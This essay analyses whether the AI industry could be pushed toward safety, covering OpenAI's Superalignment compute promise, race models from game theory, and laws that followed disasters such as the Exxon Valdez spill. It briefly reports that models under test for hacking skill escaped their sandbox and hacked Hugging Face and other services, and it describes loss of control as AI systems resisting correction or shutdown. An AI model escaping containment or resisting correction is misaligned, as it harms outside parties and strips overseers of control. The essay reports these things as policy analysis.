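# Could the AI industry be redirected toward safety, and what would it take?

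## What redirecting the AI industry would mean

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete on what those systems can do and how soon they can sell them. Redirecting the industry toward safety would mean a lasting change in which these companies spend more on preventing serious harm and hold a model back while its risks are unresolved, even when doing so loses them money or a lead over a rival. Pressure to change could come from governments, investors, customers, courts, the companies' own staff or a bad enough accident.

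Frontier companies are those that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to their models. Consumers pay a subscription for a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and businesses pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes, usually to build the model into their own software. Both also buy agents, which are models set up to carry out a long task by themselves, such as writing and testing a program.

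AI companies get money from investors as well as customers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk invested $38 million in its first years. By the spring of 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, a news report on Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit over that transformation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued on the witness stand that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Much of the money buys computing power, or "compute". Goldman (2025) described a partnership between OpenAI and the chipmaker AMD, worth tens of billions of dollars, for hundreds of thousands of chips and roughly six gigawatts of capacity, about three times what the Hoover Dam can generate. Investors on this scale expect a return, so any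 plan for redirection has to account for how they would respond.

In this section, "safety" means preventing three kinds of harm. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act on aims that nobody gave them and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The third is accidents by agents, in which a system does damage while carrying out a task that people set. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, some models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts code. Fortune (2026) adds that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. In a case like this, it is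 hard to separate an accident from a loss of control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sorts precautions by stage as well as by type of harm: containment during research, then monitoring of models at work inside the company, then safeguards against misuse and misbehavior after release.

### Paradigms, trajectories and disruption

Many hopes for a safer industry rest on the idea that technology will change by itself, and economists have two well-developed theories of how that happens. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, applied the word "paradigm" from the philosophy of science to engineering. A technical paradigm is the shared way of building a technology that guides what engineers try next. According to Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, it contains know-how that no blueprint captures, a common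 view of how to improve things, and a basic model of the product that everyone refines. A trajectory is the path those refinements follow. For aircraft, one can trace it in measures such as wing load, take-off weight, speed and range.

The current paradigm in AI is the large general model, which engineers train on vast data and then make into an agent. Its trajectory is toward more compute, more data and more training by trial and error. Engineers judge progress by scores on harder tests and by the length of the tasks a model can finish.

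Cimoli and Dosi argue that a technological paradigm shapes the rate and direction of change regardless of what the market rewards, because engineers search close to the techniques they already know and build on what they did before. If they are right, customers who start asking for safer AI will mostly get safer versions of the same technology.

Maturity does not make a technology safe under this theory. Engineers improve the qualities they count as progress, and safety may or may not be among them. There is one partial exception. Cimoli and Dosi observe that progress keeps creating imbalances which engineers must then fix: a faster machine tool needs harder cutting materials, and these force changes in other parts of the machine. A hazard that blocks further progress will get attention in the same way. A company cannot sell agents that wreck its customers' files, so it has every reason to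 cure them of it. A hazard that falls on strangers blocks nothing. Nor is there any reason to expect that the next paradigm will be safer than this one, since paradigms emerge, as the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* summarizes Dosi's argument, from technical and economic forces acting together. (Heavy investment can also keep a paradigm in place whether or not it is the best available, a state called lock-in.)

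The business scholar Clayton Christensen used "disruption" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a process in which a smaller company with fewer resources successfully challenges established ones. According to *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015), established firms keep improving their products for their most demanding customers until the products exceed what other customers need. An entrant wins those neglected customers with something simpler and often cheaper, or finds people who had never bought such a product. It then improves its product and moves into the main market. For example, Xerox sold large copiers to large corporations, and small organizations made do with carbon paper until challengers introduced personal copiers in the late 1970s. Uber did not disrupt taxis under this definition, because it went after people who already took them.

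The evidence for disruptive innovation began with disk drives. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes how established firms led whenever a new drive was better on the measures customers already valued, such as capacity, while entrants led when a drive was worse on those measures but small, light and rugged. A disruptive product therefore starts out inferior and wins on some other quality, and the paper's examples are size, price, accessibility and convenience. Safety could be another if enough buyers wanted it and could accept slightly less capability. But a cheap, carelessly made product can win customers in the same way.

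A start-up might offer OpenAI's and Google's existing customers a frontier model that is both better and safer. In the theory, this is a sustaining innovation, an improvement for existing buyers, and Christensen and colleagues expect established firms to respond by matching the product or buying the company. Only 6% of the disk-drive entrants that tried this succeeded. The start-up would probably fail, but it could still help redirect the industry, since the aim is largely to get rivals to copy safety features.

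### Three kinds of change and four tests

If technology will not become safer on its own, something has to push it in that direction. A new technology could do so by making safe systems cheaper to build or dangerous ones harder to build. New rules and incentives, such as a law, a damages award, a change of owners or a customer's refusal to buy, change what is profitable without changing the technology. A market shock, such as a financial crash or a sudden flood of cheap competitors, changes which companies survive and how much money they have.

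In practice these work together, and a shock seldom has much effect alone. Cimoli and Dosi argue that lasting shocks to prices or demand can irreversibly shift an industry from one paradigm to another "whenever such an alternative exists." Where none is ready, a shock can still focus the search for one, but that search takes time. If AI spending crashed before a safer design was available, the result might simply be fewer companies building the same technology.

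People can also easily mistake an announcement for a change. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability, a call that *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) analyzes. Making the call did not by itself require Anthropic to give anything up. Four tests help to tell whether an industry has changed course or only said so.

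1. Money, computing power and staff have moved. In AI the telling item is compute, because every team wants more of it than there is.
2. Someone can stop a release. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. What counts is which people, and whether any of them can say no to the person who wants to ship.
3. Outsiders can check. A company that marks its own work may be marking it honestly, but nobody else can know.
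4. The change survives when it becomes costly. A company with money to spare and no rival close behind can pass the other three without giving up much.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to get AI systems much smarter than humans to do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that, over four years, it would devote to this problem 20% of the compute it had "secured to date."

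That wording was ambiguous. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never learned how the compute would be spread over the four years. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, the team might have been due 20 units each year, 5 units each year, or a little for three years and most of it in the last. The first reading would give the team four times as much compute as the second. The promise was also based on what OpenAI had "secured to date," so the promised share of its total compute would shrink as the company grew. Once OpenAI had 1,000 units, even 20 units a year would be 2% of the total.

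About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. How bad that figure looks depends on which total it is measured against, for the reason just given, but Kahn's sources were measuring against the 2023 total. OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, in May 2024, within days of Sutskever and Leike resigning. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August 2024, including the cofounder John Schulman.

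In OpenAI's defense, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote after Leike left that they wanted safety work to concentrate more on testing models under development and less on theory about future ones, so compute may have gone to safety in another form. In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked OpenAI how it was carrying out its 20% promise or, if it was not, what percentage of compute safety research received. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise, so the request for a percentage no longer applied. But BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI now described the promise as 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years." The 2023 announcement had presented Superalignment as an addition to existing work on misuse, bias and disinformation. Under the new wording, that existing work could count toward the 20%.

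Nobody on the team could stop a release, and its leaders could not even get the chips they needed. OpenAI's board did have power, and used it to fire Altman in November 2023, with Sutskever voting in favor. The staff revolted, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute worsened from then on because the team had lost Sutskever, the only person with enough standing to argue for more. One source disagreed and said the shortage dated from the start, which would mean the promise of compute was already in difficulty before the conflict over Altman.

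Outsiders learned all this from leaks. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back equity from former employees who criticized it. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would remove it.

Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI lost another group, the AGI Readiness team, at the end of 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at the company and left at that point, testified in Musk's lawsuit that its mission would be hard to achieve without such work. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that in cross-examination she was asked whether she understood that developing AI takes massive amounts of compute, of the sort OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. The serious argument behind that question is that a company needs products to bring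 in money, money to get compute, and compute to do safety research on frontier models. The argument may well be right, but it is also a reason to let safety wait whenever compute is short, as it was throughout this period.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, its trial-and-error training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also introduced a monitoring system that, Constantin reports, adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, not to that of the whole company. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the system. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. OpenAI supplied these figures itself and decided for itself when to resume. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire,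 METR and Transluce, that are to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

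## How competition sets the level of safety

A company that holds a model back for three months of testing may lose customers to a competitor that releases a less thoroughly tested one sooner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out how much care a company can take and still compete with its rivals.

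### A race between two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each company has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a company down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because their systems are never finished.

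A company that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives everyone 0, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the company gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the company does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two companies, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader would like to set s as high as it can and still win. Its limit depends on what the rival can do:

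- The rival can stand aside. The leader then wins, and the rival's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- The rival can cut corners. To make up the gap it has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ as well.

Cutting corners is worthwhile when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest level of safety the leader can sustain is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

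If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader can set its safety as high as s = 0.4 and still win, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The rival gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by standing aside, and it would have to drop its safety to 0.2 to win, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader chose s = 0.6, the rival could win with safety just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, against 0.3 for standing aside, so it would cut corners and win. The chance of disaster would still be about 60%, and the leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.4 to about 0.2.

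Halving the enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, or doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4, doubles the safety the leader can maintain without risking losing the race, from 0.4 to 0.8. This cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. When two companies are exactly level, neither can take any precautions without risking losing.

The formula does not include the leader's good intentions. In the model, every company loses everything it hoped to win if there is a disaster, but each still takes the risk because it prefers that to losing to a competitor.

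### More companies and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then model a race among any number of companies, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters a lot and skimping on safety gains little. The chance of disaster falls as μ rises and as enmity falls, and it also depends on what the companies know. Their formulas give the following results for an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, which makes the range of capability as wide as the range of safety.

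| What each company knows | Chance of disaster with two companies | Chance of disaster with five |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More companies usually mean more danger. The exception is when each company knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 4, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two companies and 4.0% with five. Only weak companies take chances in that case, and a weak company is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

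In the model, danger is lowest when companies know no one's capability, not even their own. But more knowledge does not always mean more danger. When enmity is fairly low and skill does not dominate, it is safer for companies to know everyone's capability than only their own, because some discover that they have a comfortable lead. The table shows this exception, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge it in the body of their paper, though they summarize the result as danger rising the more companies know.

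*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that risk rises with the number of companies, using a much more detailed model. In it, companies divide their compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers as AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies racing, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and Gan fitted the model to it, so only the differences between the figures are informative. Those differences also depend on the assumption that an extra company makes the others race harder but adds no danger of its own. When Gan dropped that assumption, the total risk still rose with each company added.

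### When safer technology invites more risk

Making safety easier to achieve can backfire, even if competition limits how safe a company can be. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper about rival states. In each round of their model, two rivals choose whether to wait, deploy a cautious version of a technology, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. Their knowledge grows by chance as they wait, and a rival that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy with no risk.

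In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one rival starts ahead. Deploying the cautious version carries a 5% risk of disaster. What the rivals do depends on the risk of the powerful version:

- Above about 20%, both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the cautious version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys the cautious version. If they draw level, both deploy the powerful one.
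- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have, whatever their positions.

If researchers reduce the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16%, each deployment of it becomes safer, but the rivals no longer hold back from deploying it. With the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. This is risk compensation, the same effect as when drivers with better brakes drive faster.

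A safety advance is more likely to backfire when enmity between rivals is low. Bitter rivals are already using the most dangerous version of the technology, so making it safer helps. Friendlier rivals have been holding back from using that version, and a modest safety improvement can tempt them to start. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large, or work on a less powerful version that could replace the dangerous one.

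The jump is that large partly because rivals in the model have only a few versions to choose from, so they cannot take slightly more risk. In Gan's model, companies can adjust their speed gradually, and faster racing offsets only part of the benefit of better safety research. If each month of safety research achieved 25% more and companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, companies raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the risk falls only to 66%. For larger improvements in safety research, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. If AI companies behave this way, safety research is still worth doing, but forecasts that ignore their response will overstate its benefits.

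Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the simpler model about close races. In their model, a company or state that is somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. If it hates to lose and its inferior technology has a fair chance of winning, it will deploy that technology at once and accept the risk. If it had caught up, it could have achieved the same performance more safely. A competitor that is hopelessly behind tends to give up, so the danger is greatest somewhere between a level race and a hopeless one.

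Some experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices also raised that player's chance of a setback at the end. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled if the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the round before. Players were also somewhat more careful when they were ahead, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions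 had failed, and a volunteer risking a private setback differs from a company risking a public disaster. The response to an opponent's choice is the better-supported finding, and it suggests that one company's visible carelessness can make others careless too.

### Safety work that companies would have paid for anyway

According to an argument from 2026, AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work, because a model that misbehaves damages the brand and invites lawsuits and regulation. A profit-seeking company will therefore spend on safety until the last dollar brings in as much as the last dollar spent on capability. This is an equilibrium, so the company will tend to return to it if its spending shifts.

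Suppose a company would have spent $100 million on training its models not to take harmful actions, and a charity pays for $10 million of the same work. The company can now spend $90 million for the same amount of safety work, leaving it $10 million more for capability. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who takes a job that the company would have filled anyway, though one who cares about the result may do the job better.

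A second equilibrium arises from how people respond to incidents. Alarming incidents worry companies, governments and the public, which leads to more safety effort and fewer incidents, and then the worry fades. Effort settles at the level that seems adequate given the incidents people have seen, which may be much too low. On this account, the Hugging Face breach raised both equilibria by showing companies that the commercial cost of an escape was higher than they had thought.

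The argument that outside safety work replaces what companies would do themselves is strongest for work a company needs to sell its current products, and much weaker for research on dangers that no customer has met yet. OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the chips it asked for, so an outside group doing that research would not have been replacing anything.

It also assumes that the amount of safety work is fixed and that someone will supply it. But research can make safety work cheaper. If an outside group finds a way to monitor agents at a tenth of the cost, a company may monitor ten times as many for the same money. Companies also don't know exactly how much they gain from the last dollar they spend on safety, so their budgets can stay too low for years, as OpenAI's arguably did before the breach. Funders can usefully ask whether the company would have done the work within a few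 months anyway.

### If the race has no finishing line

The model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes a single winner, which may be wrong for AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. The advantage of being first may also be small, because a company that enters a market later can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, and knows more about what buyers and regulators want.

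Gan's model allows for this, since arriving early improves a company's chance of the commercial prize without guaranteeing it. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. When Gan made the prize half as sensitive to arriving early, the chance of catastrophe in the model fell from 75% to 49%. In the extreme case where every company publishes its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Companies that publish late, or hold back their best findings, keep some of the advantage and so some of the reason to race.

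Companies also deal with each other more than once. Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, warn that models of a single encounter are likely to make people too pessimistic. They treat the problem as a choice between cooperating, which means developing AI responsibly, and defecting. Five things can make a company more likely to cooperate: its trust, which is the probability p it assigns to the other company cooperating, and the four payoffs, for which the table uses invented values.

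| What the two companies do | Payoff to the first company | What would encourage cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | A higher payoff ("shared upside") |
| Only the first is careful | 0 | A higher payoff ("low exposure") |
| Only the first is careless | 8 | A lower payoff ("low advantage") |
| Both are careless | 2 | A lower payoff ("shared downside") |

With these numbers, if p is the chance that its rival is careful, a careful company expects 6p and a careless one expects 8p + 2(1 − p), or 6p + 2. Carelessness is better by 2 whatever p is, so trusting the rival gives a company no reason to be careful. If customers punish a company that is careless alone, so that it gets 5 instead of 8, being careful is better when p is above two-thirds. If a careful company also gets 1 instead of 0 when its rival is careless, that threshold falls to a half. Small changes in payoffs can therefore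 make the problem one that better communication could solve.

Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level general AI before it did. Such a promise would reduce the danger of a close race if rivals believed it, but OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate, which sets a rising threshold. Neither company is in danger while the more advanced one stays below this threshold. Once it moves above, they share a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies can race or pace themselves, with the leader pausing when it gets too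 far above the threshold.

In the main analysis, when the risk is low, the only stable outcome is for both companies to race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable. Self-interested companies can therefore restrain themselves without a government, but only if they believe the danger is serious. A company that underestimates the danger will race when it would have been better off pacing.

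Safety research favors pacing when it raises the threshold faster, because less is lost by waiting for it to rise. But it favors racing when it makes being above the threshold less dangerous, much as Stafford and colleagues found.

Repeated competition also changes how information about rivals affects safety. In a single race, a company is tempted to cut corners when it knows a rival is close. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. This matters in practice because frontier companies use models internally before releasing them. Companies also need enough time to respond to cheating. Askell and colleagues note that if AI advances fast enough, development becomes more like a single race again.

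### Customers and the law

The race model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, which appear to matter a great deal in other industries. Drug companies gain by reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum standard. In the race model, a penalty for disaster would lower the value of winning recklessly. Some people in the industry hope for a "race to the top," in which companies compete to be seen as the safest.

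*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot could give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The firms suffer when it makes mistakes, so they pay for extra safety training. Competition improves safety here by making the firms spend more on this training than would maximize the profits of their industry as a whole, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals.

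The provider, by contrast, gains from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. These do not reflect the full benefit to the firms and their customers, so it may spend too little on safety. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises this spending, but a strict minimum cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Frontier companies are the providers here, but they also run their own chatbots, and a bad answer from one damages their reputation, so their incentives are probably somewhat better than the model implies.

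Tsoy deliberately left out catastrophic risks, which customer pressure does the least to reduce. A buyer can notice bad legal advice and cancel a subscription, but it is much harder to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the victims may not be customers. Askell and colleagues compared this with a 2018 car recall over faulty brake parts, which could have harmed pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Regulators know how to test brakes, and courts can make the manufacturer pay. Askell and colleagues doubted that companies or regulators could yet measure the risk from AI well. They added that liability deters a company only if courts can keep up with the technology and can still enforce a judgment after the accident.

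## Accidents and warnings as triggers of change

Many laws that make companies take more care followed disasters. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a journal article on environmental law, gives three American examples. Congress set up the Superfund cleanup program after the discovery of contamination at Love Canal, passed a law on emergency planning after the Bhopal disaster in India, and passed a law on oil spills after the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez. Congress has also failed to act after many other disasters, including oil spills much larger than the one from the Exxon Valdez. A disaster caused by AI would therefore not guarantee change, though some people conclude that the industry will not change without one.

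### How a harm becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon explained new laws as the meeting of three "streams" that mostly run separately:

- **Problems.** These are the conditions that officials and the public have come to think the government should do something about.
- **Proposals.** Specialists, officials and lobbyists draft and revise these, often for years before anyone powerful takes an interest.
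- **Politics.** This covers the public mood, election results and who holds office.

A major law becomes likely when people are worried about a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the politicians in power want to act. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. These windows tend to close quickly, so a proposal usually has to be drafted before one opens to have a chance of becoming law.

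A disaster mainly affects the first stream. Political scientists call a sudden, rare and harmful event a focusing event. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, such events can expose policy failures and mobilize people to fix them, but their effects vary over time and between fields. Thomas Birkland, who has studied them most systematically, found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) that most of them change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that interest groups then fight over how far the issue should spread. After a tanker accident, for example, environmental groups might blame the whole shipping industry while the ship's owner blames one captain.

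The kind of harm also affects how much change follows an accident. Birkland's *After Disaster* contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The spill did highly visible damage. The nuclear accident, which had intangible effects and happened when opinion on nuclear power was already polarized, led to fewer concrete results.

### The Exxon Valdez

On March 24, 1989, the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had by then spent 14 years trying to pass a general law on who pays for oil spills. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) is a first-hand account of that effort by Walter Jones, the congressman who sponsored the bill. The House passed a version in five different Congresses and the Senate passed its own twice, but the two never agreed on one text.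 The main dispute was over preemption, or whether the federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Jones wanted a single national system, but many states did not want to lose their own liability laws and cleanup funds.

Earlier spills had not led to a general law on oil spills. The tanker Argo Merchant leaked about 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in the winter of 1976–77. The House passed a bill nine months after the ship ran aground, but the Senate passed a different one only ten days before its session ended, which left no time to reconcile them. The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off France in 1978, and a well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked at least 125 million gallons starting in June 1979. In 1980 Congress turned to toxic waste, and negotiators dropped the oil provisions from the Superfund law. The Reagan administration then opposed the oil spill bill until 1984.

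Jones introduced his latest version on March 16, 1989, according to a timeline from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The Exxon Valdez hit the reef eight days later.

Mulkern (2010) interviewed people who had followed or worked on the law for *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*. They recalled striking pictures from Alaska, voters who pressed both parties to act, and a president, George H. W. Bush, who wanted an environmental record to run on. Even so, the bill stalled again. Both chambers had passed versions by November 1989, but in June 1990 Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, reported that little had happened since. Ridgeway (1990), in *Oil Slicks*, blamed lobbying by the shipping and oil industries.

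Further accidents kept pressure on Congress. NOAA's *It Took More Than the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (2015) describes three spills in US waters within 24 hours in June 1989, and ships and pipelines spilled another 8 million gallons along the coast over the following year. Congress unanimously passed the final bill, which did not preempt state oil spill laws, and Bush signed it on August 18, 1990, almost 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

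The Oil Pollution Act made those responsible for a spill pay for the cleanup and for economic and environmental damage, with no limit if they had been grossly negligent. It required companies to have response plans and to pay into a fund for spills. It also required tankers to have double hulls, so that a hole in the outer hull might not release oil. Owners had to phase in double hulls between 1995 and 2015.

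Tankers and barges spilled about 5,300 tonnes of oil a year into North American waters in the 1990s and about 200 tonnes a year in the 2010s, according to the National Academies' *Oil in the Sea IV* (2022). Spills were already falling before the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA 90), so it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the law. To estimate its effect, Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, modeled the number of spills each year from 1976 to 2004 using the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, and the price of oil. They then added a term for the years from 1991 onward, the law's first full year being 1991. With the other factors held constant, there were about 63% fewer spills of more than 10,000 gallons in a year after the law, before counting any benefit from double hulls. If the earlier pattern had continued, the model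 predicts 26 such spills in 2004, compared with the five that occurred.

The 63% estimate may be too high, because a term that switches on in 1991 also captures anything else that changed around then, such as new international shipping rules. But the timing suggests that the threat of large bills and closer inspection reduced spills considerably before the new ships arrived. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that no vessel spilled more than a million gallons in US waters from 1991 to 1995, the first such stretch in records going back to 1973, and that double hulls could not be the reason because owners had barely begun to phase them in. Double hulls did help later, reducing the average size of a spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges in accidents from 2001 to 2008, according to *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident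 oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011).

### Equifax

In September 2017 Equifax, which collects records of how people repay their debts, announced that hackers had stolen the Social Security numbers of about 145 million American adults. A staff report described in the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) called the breach "entirely preventable". Of all data breaches, this was the most likely to lead to a national law on data security or privacy.

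According to Politico's *After Equifax breach, anger but no action in Congress* (2018), industry groups, security experts, privacy advocates and lawmakers of both parties agreed that Congress should replace 48 differing state standards, but they could not agree on a replacement. The political climate was also unfavorable. President Trump and the Republican Congress had spent the year cutting regulation and had already repealed more than a dozen of the previous administration's rules, according to an Associated Press report quoted by Dissent (2017) in *Public shaming likely but GOP wary of new laws after Equifax breach*.

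Within a year of the Equifax breach, attention had moved on. A privacy advocate told Axios (*After Equifax's mega-breach, nothing changed*, 2018) that when congressional staff called for advice, the first thing they now mentioned was Cambridge Analytica, a scandal over the misuse of Facebook data. Axios observed that cybersecurity has about one event a year that is supposed to change everything but doesn't.

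The breach did have some effect. Congress gave people the right to freeze their credit records for free, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in their name. Quartz's *It will soon be free to freeze (and unfreeze) your US credit* points out that the same law also loosened restrictions on banks. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay up to $700 million to settle regulators' claims, according to the Washington Examiner's *Capital One hack may force hearings, but little more*. New York imposed security rules on credit bureaus, and California passed a general privacy law, though the California law owed more to Europe's example than to the Equifax breach.

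Congress still has not passed a comprehensive data privacy law. In June 2026, nearly nine years after the breach, a House panel held a hearing on another bill, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Mondaq's *Here We Go Again* attributes the repeated failures to disputes over whether federal law should override state privacy laws, of which there are now 22, and whether individuals should be able to sue.

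### Why one disaster worked and the other did not

Preemption held up both bills, so oil was not an easy subject either, but one advantage of the oil bill was that Congress had already done most of the work. Jones and the Senate had spent years bargaining over liability limits and the size of the fund. In 1986 the Senate had passed a version that left state laws alone, and Congress had approved a tax on oil to pay for the fund, to take effect once a spill law passed. Lawmakers therefore needed to choose between known options after the Exxon Valdez spill, whereas after the Equifax breach they agreed on wanting a law but had no shared draft to work from.

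That may also explain why repeated accidents helped in one case and not the other. Each new spill in 1989 and 1990 put pressure on a specific group of negotiators to finish a specific bill, whereas each new data breach restarts a general conversation about privacy. Two other differences probably mattered too. Television could show oil-soaked otters but had no comparable images of stolen Social Security numbers, and Bush wanted an environmental law while Trump wanted fewer regulations. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

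### Governments turn away from AI risk in 2025

AI policy moved quickly in 2023 without any disaster. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, dates the change to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which alarmed many people by showing what the technology could do. Within about a year, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a voluntary code for AI developers, Britain hosted a safety summit, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models.

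By 2025 governments had reversed much of this. In February the US and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US removed "safety" from its own institute's name. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability. Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them. In June the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

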